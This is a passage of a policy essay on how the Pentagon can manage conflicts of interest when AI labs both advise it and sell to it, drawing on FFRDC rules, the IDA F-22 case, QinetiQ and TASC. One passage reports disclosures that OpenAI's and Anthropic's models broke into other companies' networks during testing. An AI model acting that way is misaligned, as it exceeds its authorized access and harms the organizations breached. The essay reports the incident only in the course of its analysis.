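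This ban would probably constrain the lab, but much of its conflict of interest would remain. If Palantir builds a targeting system on the lab's model, the lab may earn money every time an analyst uses it, so it would still have a reason to call its model ready. The ban would do more to keep the lab's advice impartial about the rest of the system, such as whether the cameras are good enough or the software shows uncertainty clearly, because the lab would not be selling those parts.

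#### Requirements the lab helped to write

Before the Pentagon asks for bids, someone has to write the product's requirements. Suppose a lab's engineer recommends that a new system read 2,000 pages at once, and only that lab's model can do so. The requirement may be reasonable, but it rules out every other lab before the bidding starts. A lab that helped write a requirement could be barred from bidding on the resulting contract and on follow-on contracts for a few years.

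General conflict-of-interest law already contains such restrictions. A contracting officer could put a specific ban in both the advisory agreement and the later request for bids. The ban should cover agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 awards were "other transactions", flexible agreements used for prototypes. It should also stop the lab from supplying its model through another bidder. Otherwise the lab could write a requirement that suited its model and let a partner submit the bid.

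The cost depends on the size of the later contract. Suppose a lab would make $200,000 in profit from a $2 million job writing requirements. The contract that follows is worth $200 million, and the lab thinks it has a 25 percent chance of winning and would keep 20 percent as profit. Its expected profit from bidding is:

$200 million × 0.25 × 0.20 = $10 million

That is 50 times the profit from the advice, so the lab would turn down the advisory job. On these assumptions, it would accept only if the later contract were worth less than $4 million. The ban would therefore keep labs that advise on minor purchases from competing for the later contracts, but it would mostly deter labs from advising on major ones.

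The Pentagon could reduce that loss by publishing a draft of the requirement and inviting every lab to comment. A lab that answered a public request could still bid, because its rivals could see the request and answer it too. Only a lab that drafted the requirement or advised on it privately would be barred from bidding. The FFRDC rule makes a similar distinction by letting centers answer requests for information but not compete for the contract.

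Rivals would help detect breaches, because they read the requests for bids closely, know which features belong to which model, and have money at stake. The Pentagon would have to help them by recording who wrote each draft and which companies attended the meetings. A lab could be excluded from the competition for a breach. Informal influence would be harder to detect, particularly if a lab's engineers worked in the same office as the officials who wrote the requirement. Officials might also use a lab's model to help draft the text. Barring the lab for that would go too far, but the officials should record the model's use and ask someone else to check the draft.

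#### Information from classified work

A lab that works on classified programs may learn how the military tests models, where a rival's model fails and what the Pentagon plans to buy next. The Pentagon could write a version of the FFRDC rule on privileged access into the lab's contract, barring the lab from using such information in its commercial business or in bids for other government work.

Security law already forbids a lab from releasing classified material to its customers. The new ban would add protection against using that material without disclosing it. For example, an engineer who learned from a secret test that a rival's model misread certain maps could tell colleagues to improve their own model's map reading without revealing anything about the test.

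Training a model on contract documents is a particular danger because a lab can sell the same weights to everyone. A company can return a rival's drawings at the end of a contract, but a lab cannot reliably remove everything a model has learned from a set of documents. The lab would have to keep any model trained on classified data separate from its commercial models, and give up the improvements the data might have brought to its other products. It might also have to keep engineers who had seen a rival's results away from commercial work on the same problem for a year or so. These restrictions seem manageable for a large lab if only a small team does the classified work, but they would quickly become more burdensome if the lab wanted its best researchers to move freely between projects.

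The Pentagon could detect some breaches by inspecting access logs and requiring the lab to list the data used to train each commercial model. It could also place invented facts, such as the name of a nonexistent airfield, in its test documents and then check whether the lab's commercial models reproduce them. If a model did, that would be strong evidence that the lab had trained it on the documents. The Pentagon could then withhold payment or remove the lab's access.

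None of this would catch an engineer who used a lesson they remembered. When Ramo's firm turned to satellites, it could benefit from the missile program without copying a secret document. A ban on using general experience would be nearly impossible to enforce and unfair to engineers, who cannot forget what they have learned. Rivals could do little to help enforce it, because they would not know what the lab had seen.

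The ban would therefore work for documents and data but not for know-how. The Pentagon could better protect each lab's rivals by limiting what that lab sees. A lab helping to fix its own model needs that model's test results but can usually do the job without seeing anyone else's.

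## Impartiality rules for companies that advise and sell

Even if the Pentagon limits what a lab sees, it is still taking advice from a company with something to sell. Federal agencies have long taken advice from consultants and engineering firms in the same position, under a general rule on organizational conflicts of interest that covers contractors of every kind. An FFRDC must be free of such conflicts, but the general rule also lets officials manage a conflict or waive the rule instead of turning the company away.

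### Three kinds of conflict

Procurement lawyers divide organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds. According to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, Congress used the same names when it ordered new definitions in 2022:

- Biased ground rules: a company helps set the terms of a purchase and could tilt them toward its own product. For example, a lab might advise the Pentagon to buy only models that can operate a computer unaided, which its own model does best.
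- Impaired objectivity: a company judges something in which it has a stake. For example, a lab might assess whether its own model is reliable enough to manage ammunition supplies.
- Unequal access to information: a company learns something through one contract that helps it win another. For example, a lab might see the questions that the Pentagon will use to compare competing models.

One job can involve all three. An engineer on loan from a lab might help design a test, run it on the lab's own model, and see the rivals' scores.

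These conflicts of interest need different remedies. Excluding a lab from a later competition deals with biased ground rules, and giving every bidder the same information can cure unequal access. Impaired objectivity is the hardest to cure because the lab has a stake in the outcome for as long as it sells the product. A firewall between teams can stop information from spreading, but it does much less about a stake that the whole company shares.

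### The rule in force

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) is based on two principles, preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment and preventing unfair competitive advantage. It also sets limits for some specific situations, but it does not use the three names.

| What the company does | Limit | Exceptions, apart from a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the engineering of a system that it is not responsible for building | May not supply the system or its major components | None |
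| Helps write a work statement for a competitive purchase | May not supply what the government buys with it | The company is the only source, took part in the development and design, or was one of several companies that helped |
| Evaluates offers to the government | May not evaluate its own offers or a competitor's | Allowed with proper safeguards for objectivity |
| Sees other companies' proprietary information while advising | Must agree to protect it and use it only for that job | Information that its owner gave freely or that is available elsewhere |

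The first row describes the job Ramo-Wooldridge did on the Atlas missile. The limit is narrow. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant may not supply the turbines but may supply the navigation equipment. Similarly, a lab that directed the engineering of a targeting system could not supply the model inside it but could sell the Navy the same model for payroll.

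Contracting officers apply the rule case by case. They must look for conflicts early and avoid, neutralize or mitigate any significant one before awarding the contract. The usual remedy is to restrict the company's future work for a fixed period. If no remedy works, the officer can withhold the contract or ask for a waiver, which a senior official may grant when applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict. It goes into the contract file, but the rule does not require anyone to publish it.

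The rule has barely changed since the 1960s, according to *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Much of the guidance therefore comes from decisions on bid protests, in which companies challenge contract awards. The 2022 statute followed public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone.

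The FAR Council responded in January 2025 with a proposed rule that would create a new subpart 3.12 for conflicts (Federal Register, 2025). But the overhaul of Part 3 that September did not adopt the proposal, which the Council left to a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The comparison in Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) shows that the interim text of Part 9 keeps the old limits almost word for word, so it makes little difference here which version an officer uses.

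A new rule could be looser on impaired objectivity, the kind of conflict that matters most for AI labs. A 2011 proposal, which the Council later withdrew, would have let agencies accept that risk without a formal waiver. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025), a legal blog post, describes the 2011 proposal as a preview of many of the key changes in the 2025 one. If the final rule includes this change, the Pentagon could rely on a lab's assessment of its own model with less paperwork.

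### What the labs agreed to advise on

The best public evidence of what the labs advise on is a set of more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements from July 2025 provide for a two-way exchange of information. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

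Under the agreements, the labs give the Pentagon feedback on its strategies for adopting frontier AI. They brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they take part in exercises that simulate real situations. They also provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that future models might pose. Google's extra duties include briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on using AI responsibly.

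The labs may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets (test questions for military uses). These are meant to help the labs refine their models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

The labs' feedback on strategy is a mild case of biased ground rules. Because four rivals all give feedback, no single lab can easily steer the Pentagon toward its own model. But all four would benefit if the Pentagon bought more frontier AI. Suppose the Army could sort maintenance records with a frontier model for $50 million a year or with ordinary search software for $2 million. The labs would disagree about which model to buy, but none would have a commercial reason to recommend the search software.

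A lab that trains its model on the questions in the Pentagon's benchmark datasets could get a high score without making the model more useful. Companies that signed agreements later, such as Nvidia and Reflection AI, might also be at a disadvantage if they had not seen the same questions. The Pentagon could give every competitor the same practice questions and keep a second set that no lab has seen.

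Some advice will also reach the Pentagon without a formal briefing. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help government employees use OpenAI's system. An officer who asks one of these engineers whether the model can handle a new task is getting advice from the seller. The amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

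### Whether prototype agreements escape the rule

All four July 2025 agreements are for prototypes, and at least OpenAI's and Anthropic's are other transactions. By law, an other transaction is not a procurement contract, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not govern it. Subpart 9.5 covers contracts, so it probably does not apply to these agreements unless the parties write its terms into them. The Intercept does not mention any conflict-of-interest terms, but the redacted text could contain some.

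The labs may gain less from this than one would expect, because the rule would fit their advice poorly even if it applied:

- Feedback on strategy would count only if it led "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement. Even then, the labs could point to the exceptions for companies that took part in the development and for work statements that several companies helped write.
- The limit on evaluation covers offers. A forecast about next year's models is not an evaluation of an offer, so only the general principle against conflicting roles would apply, and the officer would have to decide what to do about it.
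- The limits on information mainly protect other companies' secrets and the records of a particular competition. The Pentagon's own long-term plans for AI may be neither.

The rule was designed for purchases with a clear beginning and end, but the labs advise continuously on a market in which they all sell.

Other transaction agreements make conflict-of-interest rules harder to enforce. With an ordinary contract, a losing bidder can protest that the winner had a conflict of interest, so rivals help enforce the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) generally does not hear such protests about awards of other transactions.

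The other difference is that a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition, which the law allows if the Pentagon chose the company competitively. A favorable judgment on a $200 million prototype could therefore be worth far more to a lab than the prototype itself, so a lab should not judge its own prototype.

The Pentagon could fix much of this by adding conflict terms to each agreement. The terms could list the questions the lab may not advise on, set an end date for each restriction, and let officials withhold payment after a breach.

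### Who should judge the risks

According to the contracts, the risk forecasts are justified because the labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and can help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. When it announced the awards, the CDAO credited the labs with pioneering work on the risks of frontier AI as well as its benefits.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also thinks the labs have so far given little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasized risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

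If she is right about the arms race, a Pentagon official correcting for a lab's bias would have to work out which way the lab's interest pointed in each forecast. Assuming that things are always worse than the lab claims would not work. A lab that wants to sell its current model has a reason to understate the risk that the model will fail, but it also has a reason to exaggerate what a foreign rival's model will soon do, because the Pentagon may respond by buying more AI.

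Khlaaf also questioned whether the labs were fit for the job, citing recent disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents are a good reason to doubt the labs' controls, but they also lend some support to the Pentagon's argument, since the two companies knew things about the tests that outsiders didn't and made some of them public. However, a company may have little choice about disclosing a break-in when another firm has noticed it.

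The argument that only developers know what is coming is strongest for facts about their own models, such as which model a lab is training, what early versions can do and when it plans to release the finished product. Outsiders can only guess at much of this. But judging how much danger a new ability creates, and whether the military should accept that danger, also requires knowledge of weapons, adversaries and operations, which the Pentagon has. It would make sense for the Pentagon to require the labs to provide the facts and have someone outside the labs draw the conclusions.

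### Executives in the Army Reserve

The Pentagon also gets advice from AI executives as individuals. On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four of them as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to serve as senior advisers on targeted projects. The U.S. Army Reserve identified them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the unit would work on broad matters such as recruiting and training technical people.

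Two weeks later, *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article, reported that the four would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman replied that the four would not make acquisition decisions. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, who strongly supported bringing such people into uniform. Nearly all also criticized how the Army had done it, and several officials worried that future deals with the companies would look like favoritism.

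The Army described much stricter terms in June 2026, when it commissioned three more executives. A spokesman said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. A lawyer reviews each task, and members have no part in choosing vendors.

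It is unclear how much of this was new. The spokesman cited the military's existing ethics regulations, so the duty to recuse may have applied from the start. The two accounts are also compatible, because an officer could avoid a matter while in uniform and still work on it for his company as a civilian.

Recusal can also remove the expertise that the Army wanted. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with any AI program as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. That division is sensible for an executive who also knows about hiring, but it would be less useful for an adviser whose only valuable knowledge was about the product his company sells.

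Outsiders cannot tell how well the recusals work. According to DefenseScoop, the first group influenced the Army's work in areas including autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. OpenAI had a counter-drone partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, and Meta had announced a deal with Anduril just before the ceremony. The Army gave no details of the group's work, so Weil and Bosworth may have had nothing to do with drones. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* describes Weil as a former OpenAI executive, but leaving a company does not necessarily end the conflict, because former executives often keep shares.

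The Army's terms are still stricter than any known to apply to a lab's own staff. An OpenAI engineer at a combatant command could give the same advice as a reserve officer, but the military's recusal rules would not normally apply to the engineer, who is a company employee.

### The F-22 case

Recusal also failed at an FFRDC operator, where the rules should be strongest. In 2006 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). He also sat on the boards of EDO, which made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter, and Tyco, which made small electronic parts for it.

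IDA completed two studies of the F-22 during his presidency. The first, in August 2005, estimated the aircraft's cost. The second, in May 2006, compared buying 60 aircraft under a multiyear contract with buying them year by year. The Air Force cited the second study as evidence that the multiyear contract would save about $225 million.

The Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO on July 25, 2006. At a hearing that day, John Warner, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the apparent conflict "extremely, extremely disturbing", according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006). POGO's *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"* reported that Blair held 31,787 EDO shares and stock options.

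#### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had violated IDA's standards by failing to disqualify himself from its F-22 work, but that this had no effect on either study. Blair had joined a review group for the first study, but the analysts remembered him contributing almost nothing. For the second, he signed the initial task order, received progress reports and read the finished study.

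The finding of no effect seems fairly solid. It relies partly on testimony from six analysts who had worked under Blair, which is a reason for some caution. But they testified that the savings in the final report matched the numbers in their work papers, and an investigator could check that.

Blair listed his board seats every year on his disclosure forms, and he had discussed EDO with the committee that chose him as president. They agreed that he would stay out of studies that concerned the company. When the F-22 work arrived, he decided without consulting anyone at IDA that he did not need to step aside. He reasoned that the study would not directly affect EDO, that EDO supplied only one part of the aircraft, and that he was responsible for the quality of a study Congress had requested.

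IDA had no effective check on this decision. Each year, its general counsel summarized the trustees' disclosures and sent the summary to the board chairman and to Blair, who was the president. The statutory rule on board members would not have stopped him either, because it allows outside seats when a center has an approved conflict policy, as IDA did.

Disclosure also missed a conflict that Blair did not know about. He testified that he learned only after the hearing that Tyco supplied parts for the F-22. The aircraft had about 1,000 contractors and subcontractors, so someone had to compare the list of his board seats with a list of suppliers to find such a conflict.

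#### What changed

Blair left EDO's board at the end of July 2006. In August he gave his shares to charity and gave up his options, and in September he resigned from IDA. The inspector general found IDA's oversight insufficient and noted that IDA was improving its ethics program, but made no recommendations. The case does not seem to have produced a new rule for all defense centers. By 2019 IDA had the automated screening that GAO described, but it is not clear whether the Blair case was the reason.

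The conflict rules also did not address pressure from the sponsor. The Pentagon had decided on a multiyear purchase in December 2005, more than a month before it asked IDA for the second study. The law required evidence of substantial savings, and the Air Force relied entirely on IDA's study to provide it. A negative finding would have disrupted a plan already in the budget. That probably put more pressure on IDA than its president's interest in a maker of missile launchers did.

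The most important fact for AI labs may be that the conflict was so small. EDO's launcher contract was less than 3 percent of its sales and less than half of 1 percent of the F-22's cost, but the inspector general still thought Blair should have stepped aside. No lab that assessed its own model could meet that standard, so the Pentagon can apply only parts of the FFRDC rules to labs.

### Which rules carry over

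#### Disclosure of interests

The disclosure rule for a lab's directors and advisers should also cover the company's own interests. Each piece of written advice could state which of the lab's products, contracts and partners would benefit if the Pentagon followed it. A lab that recommended wider use of AI agents would have to disclose that it sells them and charges by use. It would also have to disclose interests that may be much less obvious, such as a partner's interest in a weapons program.

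As the Blair case shows, the official who reads the disclosures must not work for the person who files them, and should check them against a list of suppliers the advice could affect. Employees' personal finances can stay confidential, but the company's interests should be public unless they are classified.

#### Recusal

Recusal works for people whose interests are separate from most of their work. An engineer who owns shares in a drone maker can avoid working on drones. A lab can also recuse itself from a narrow question, such as which vendor should win a contract or whether its own prototype has succeeded. But it could not recuse itself from every question about adopting frontier AI without ending its advice.

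The Pentagon, rather than the lab, should decide when the lab must recuse itself, because Blair probably thought he had good reasons to stay involved. A lab would probably accept recusal, since it would lose some influence but keep its right to sell. The records of meetings and drafts that would help enforce a bidding ban would also reveal most breaches of recusal.

#### Published methods

A lab could also publish how it reached its conclusions, or give the details to cleared officials if the work is secret. For a test, that means disclosing the tasks, the number of attempts, the passing score and all the results, including the failures.

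The lab should hand over its list of tests before running them. Suppose a model is not good enough for any of 20 tasks but has a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A lab that reported only its successes would therefore have an encouraging result to share nearly two-thirds of the time, while an official with the full list would see one pass and 19 failures.

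Risk forecasts need dates and probabilities. If a lab predicts a 70 percent chance that models will be able to plan a certain kind of cyberattack within a year, officials can check at the end of that year whether models can do it. One result proves little, but after 50 forecasts officials could see whether the lab regularly exaggerates some dangers and plays down others.

The rule should reveal few of a lab's trade secrets, because it would cover how the lab tests a model and not how it trains one. The lab could withhold the test questions from the public, since publishing them would let anyone train on them. A harder problem is that a lab could run the tests privately first and register only those it expects to pass. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by choosing some of the tests itself.

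#### A bar on judging one's own product

The Pentagon should not let a lab officially decide whether its own model is good enough. The existing limit is weaker because it covers only the evaluation of offers and lets a company evaluate its own offers with proper safeguards. Under a stricter rule, the lab could still test its model, which it has to do anyway, and explain the results, but someone with no stake in the sale would make the decision. This would also exclude rival labs, because they could gain if the model failed.

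This rule is easy to impose because the Pentagon chooses whose assessments to accept. A lab could still sell its products, although it might lose a sale that a more favorable assessment would have won. Breaches would be visible if every assessment named the person responsible for it. The main danger is that an overworked official signs an assessment that the lab drafted, so the official needs enough time and technical help, perhaps from outside testers, to disagree with the lab.

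Sometimes nobody outside the lab may be able to evaluate a new model quickly enough. The Pentagon could then accept the lab's own evaluation under a written waiver that named the approving official, explained the conflict of interest and expired after a few months.

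## Separating advice from sales

A waiver leaves a lab's advisers and its sales staff in one company, often with the same boss and the same kind of bonus. Structural separation puts advice and sales in different units or companies so that neither influences the other.

### What the rules allow a parent company

Under the FFRDC rules, a center may be a separate unit of a company. According to the text that Schwabe compares, the no-competition rule still lets the parent and its other subsidiaries bid for work in their own business. In principle, a lab could own a center that advises the Air Force on AI while the rest of the lab sells models to the Air Force.

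The exemption makes sense when the parent's other business has little to do with the center's work. AT&T could run Sandia and sell telephone service because Sandia did not advise anyone on telephones. A center run by an AI lab, however, would give advice about the lab's own business. Even with the exemption, the center would have to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and the Pentagon's stricter policy on parent organizations would normally rule out the lab.

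The regulation also does not define "separate" or require the unit to have its own board, computers or pay scheme. The unit must disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC", so the sponsor would see the unit's books but not necessarily the parent's sales plans.

Separation between advice and sales varies in strength. An internal firewall gives the advice and sales teams separate staff, files and computers, but they still work for the same owners. A separately governed advisory unit also has its own board and budget, although the parent company still owns it. Selling the advisory unit gives it new owners, who gain nothing when the former parent sells a product.

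### QinetiQ's firewalls

Until 2001 the British Ministry of Defence got much of its technical advice from its own Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and the agency's managers proposed bringing in private investors. In July 2001 the ministry split the agency in two. About three-quarters of the staff went to QinetiQ, a company the ministry planned to sell. The rest stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

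Britain's Ministry of Defence first favored privatizing almost all of its research agency. It changed its mind partly because American defense officials were uneasy about privatizing sensitive work, such as collaboration with foreign laboratories. Dstl, which stayed in government, kept that work and gave the ministry an adviser with no shareholders. But QinetiQ, the privatized company, was still the ministry's primary source of independent advice, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), and it also wanted to help supply the equipment it advised on.

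#### Dividing the agency

The ministry gave the two organizations separate computer and filing systems, and separate buildings where they shared a site. For three months before the legal split, it ran them as if they were already independent, to check that the arrangements worked.

Dividing the files was harder. Defense manufacturers had shared designs with the old agency as though it were part of the ministry, and now they faced a possible competitor that held those designs. The ministry classified about 148,000 records. QinetiQ could keep a manufacturer's material only if it supported continuing work for the ministry. Manufacturers received lists of what had happened to their material, but the descriptions were often too poor for them to check. The ministry had done more than the law required, and nobody sued, but the exercise damaged the manufacturers' confidence.

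#### The compliance regime

To protect its advice, the ministry set up what it called the Compliance Regime. It worked as follows:

1. QinetiQ had to tell the ministry about every potential conflict on a contract it wanted to advise or bid on.
2. It proposed a firewall, typically with separate teams, computers and files for each role.
3. The ministry approved the proposal or asked for changes.
4. A committee of QinetiQ's board oversaw the regime, with a ministry observer present.
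5. If a firewall could not manage the conflict and QinetiQ was the only source of independent advice, the ministry could force it to withdraw from the bidding.

The ministry could insist on all this because it held a "special share", which carries specified powers however few ordinary shares the government owns.

Between June 2001 and June 2006, QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts, or more than one a week. The ministry required a firewall in 43 percent of cases and saw no conflict in 36 percent. In the other 21 percent, roughly 65 cases, QinetiQ withdrew its request and did not pursue the commercial work. Those withdrawals suggest that the regime had some effect on QinetiQ's behavior, although the company may have dropped some of the work for other reasons.

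The National Audit Office concluded that the protections appeared to be working as intended, but the evidence was fairly thin. Nobody outside the company verified that the firewalls operated as agreed, and the ministry did not ask its internal auditors to examine the regime until September 2006. The number of firewalls shows that people followed the procedure, but the advice could still have been biased.

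The first years were also an easy test because QinetiQ was barred from defense manufacturing until April 2008. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report* warned that more supply contracts would create greater scope for conflict with QinetiQ's advisory role.

The firewalls also did not restrict share ownership. Managers and employees could hold up to 20 percent of the company, and the ten most senior managers' stake grew in value from £537,250 to £107 million by the time QinetiQ listed on the stock market in February 2006. An engineer barred from reading the sales team's files could still own shares that rose when that team won a contract.

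The ministry was stricter about outside owners. It refused to consider defense manufacturers as buyers when it sold the first stake in QinetiQ, and it later gained the power to make any shareholder with a material conflict of interest cut its holding to less than 10 percent. According to QinetiQ, the government can still use its special share to enforce the compliance rules and make some shareholders sell.

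A lab could copy the register of conflicts and the approval of each firewall fairly easily. But the Pentagon would have less leverage over the lab than the ministry had over QinetiQ. The ministry owned QinetiQ when it wrote the rules and still supplied about 57 percent of the company's revenue in 2006. The Pentagon has never owned a frontier lab and buys only a small part of what the labs sell.

### Northrop Grumman's sale of TASC

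Northrop Grumman builds aircraft and electronics for the Pentagon. In 2009 it also owned TASC, an advisory business with about 5,000 employees that gave defense agencies technical and administrative support. Other parts of Northrop then competed for contracts to build and maintain the systems TASC had advised on (Washington Technology, *Northrop to sell TASC for $1.65 billion*, 2009). Complaints about such arrangements had been growing for years.

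In May 2009 Congress passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which required the Pentagon to tighten its conflict-of-interest rules for major weapons programs. With some exceptions, a company that advised on such a program could no longer build the weapon, and neither could its affiliates. Northrop therefore could not have resolved its conflict by moving TASC into a separate subsidiary.

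That November, Northrop agreed to sell TASC for $1.65 billion in cash to investors led by two private equity firms, General Atlantic and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. Northrop Grumman (2009) said it was selling to meet the government's new conflict-of-interest standards quickly and to preserve TASC's culture and its appeal to employees.

The company had started preparing for a possible sale before the law passed. Its chief financial officer, James Palmer, told analysts that it had been preparing for more than a year because of where it thought its customers were heading (Biesecker, 2009). At the start of 2009 it had gathered its advisory work into one entity, which made the business easier to sell. L-3 Communications, another contractor with the same problem, chose to wait until the rules were clearer, and spun off much of its advisory work as Engility in 2012.

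Northrop could afford to sell TASC. The price was about equal to TASC's annual revenue, and Northrop planned to use the after-tax proceeds of about $1.1 billion to buy back its own shares. It expected the sale to leave earnings per share unchanged.

#### What followed

The sale closed in December 2009, and the new owners advertised TASC as "non-conflicted". The business then seems to have shrunk. When Engility agreed to buy TASC in October 2014, the two companies together expected about $2.5 billion in revenue for the year (Rayford, 2014, *Engility Moves into Definitive Agreement to Acquire TASC*). Engility's own 2014 sales were $1.4 billion (ExecutiveBiz), which leaves about $1.1 billion for TASC, compared with the $1.6 billion Northrop had expected in 2009. Defense spending also fell in those years, so the decline does not show that independence hurt the business.

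Engility completed its purchase of TASC in February 2015 in a deal worth about $1.3 billion including debt, according to Intelligence Community News' *Engility acquires TASC*. TASC had been a stand-alone company for a little over five years. In 2019, Engility became part of Science Applications International Corporation, a larger government contractor, in a $2.5 billion merger, according to Army Technology.

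These later owners did not build weapons as Northrop did, so the original conflict did not fully return. But each merger added other government work that TASC's advice might affect. For the sale of an advisory firm to have a lasting effect, the firm's client needs some control over later owners, as the British government has at QinetiQ.

The sale also left TASC more dependent on its customers. Under Northrop, it was part of a company with 120,000 employees, some of whom served other customers. After the sale, it relied on government advisory contracts and had more to lose from displeasing the officials who awarded them.

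An AI lab could sell its advisory team in the same way, but the team would lose much of what makes it useful. TASC's engineers kept their knowledge of satellites and weapons after the sale, and it stayed useful for years. A lab's advisers are valuable partly because they can see unreleased models. Within months of a sale, they would know little more about the lab's newest models than other outsiders. If the Pentagon wants advice from people with that access, a separately governed unit is the strongest separation available.

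### A separate unit for a lab

A lab could, for example, create a subsidiary with 60 employees and a budget of $30 million a year. The subsidiary would tell the Pentagon what the lab's models can and cannot do and advise on how to use them. It would sell no models and earn no commission.

#### Board

Most of the unit's directors should come from outside the lab and own no shares in it or its rivals. The Pentagon would approve them, and the lab could not remove them or the unit's head without the Pentagon's consent.

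The Pentagon already imposes something like this on some foreign-owned contractors that do classified work. Under a proxy agreement, American directors with no earlier ties to the company run the subsidiary, and the foreign owner keeps a say over only a few major decisions, such as selling or dissolving it. Companies accept these terms because they want the contracts. These agreements show that a parent can give up day-to-day control. But they are meant to protect secrets, and the owner keeps the profits, so they don't show that the subsidiary would be impartial about the parent's products.

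#### Staff and pay

The unit should hire its own employees instead of borrowing the lab's. An engineer on a one-year loan will soon need a good job back at the lab and may hesitate to criticize it in a report. For the same reason, people who leave the unit should wait perhaps two years before joining the lab's sales or product teams.

Nobody in the unit should own shares in the lab. This would be expensive because labs pay engineers partly in shares. Suppose the unit needs 20 senior engineers whom the lab would pay $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares each year. Replacing the shares with cash would cost:

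20 × $700,000 = $14 million a year

That is almost half of the unit's budget. The government also caps how much of an employee's pay it will reimburse on cost-based contracts, so the lab might have to cover part of the difference. It could do so with fixed cash payments that don't change with its share price. Otherwise the unit would have to hire people willing to accept less, though some of them might be very good.

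New employees who already own the lab's shares would have to sell them. If the lab is private, they might have to wait until the company next lets employees sell, and they should not assess its models until they have sold.

#### Data

Information from the Pentagon would stay on the unit's own computers. If the unit found a defect, it could tell the lab enough to fix it, and would record what it shared. The Pentagon could also require a trial period, like QinetiQ's three-month one, and have inspectors try to reach the unit's files from the lab's network.

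The lab would first have to sort the military material it already has. The July 2025 agreements allowed all four labs to receive military briefings and test datasets, and some of that material may be in the notes of people who also work on commercial products. A lab that started now would probably find this easier than the British ministry did, because the material has had only about a year to spread.

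#### Budget

The Pentagon should pay for the unit directly under an agreement of up to five years, like those for FFRDCs. If the lab paid, it could cut the budget after an unwelcome report, and the free advice might look like marketing.

If the Pentagon paid the unit, the unit could be afraid to criticize the Pentagon's plans, so the lab would still need to guarantee the unit's budget. The lab could put $30 million, a year's funding, in an account it cannot withdraw from.

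#### Model access and reports

The unit would need access to the same models as the lab's own testers, including unreleased versions, as soon as those testers get them. The agreement should guarantee this access, since the lab could otherwise punish criticism by withdrawing it.

The unit also has to confirm that the Pentagon received the same model it tested. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the delivered file. The same weights can behave differently with new instructions or filters, so the lab would have to report changes to those too.

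Reports should go to the Pentagon and the lab on the same day. The lab could attach a reply but could not edit the findings.

### Where the separation fails

The unit and its parent would still depend on the same model weights. If the unit finds that a model invents entries when it summarizes long maintenance records, a bank and a hospital may be using the same model to summarize their own records. A finding about an Air Force contract could therefore affect nearly everything the lab sells. In the British case, an adviser's negative report on one radar would not usually have cast doubt on every other product its company made.

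A special version for the military would help only a little. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes documents that refer to "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work. One version of the contract defined them as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. Such models probably start from commercial weights, in which case they will share many of the commercial models' defects. The lab could train a separate model for the Pentagon, but that could cost many times the unit's annual budget and would probably produce a worse model.

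The unit would also need help from the lab's researchers. When a model fails a test, the people who trained it are often the only ones who can say whether the cause was the training data, the test or a recent change. They could answer slowly or leave out something embarrassing, and they might learn from the unit's questions what the Pentagon is testing. Putting every question in writing and keeping the replies would discourage obvious obstruction, but it would also slow down the quick conversations that make access to these people valuable.

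#### Computing power

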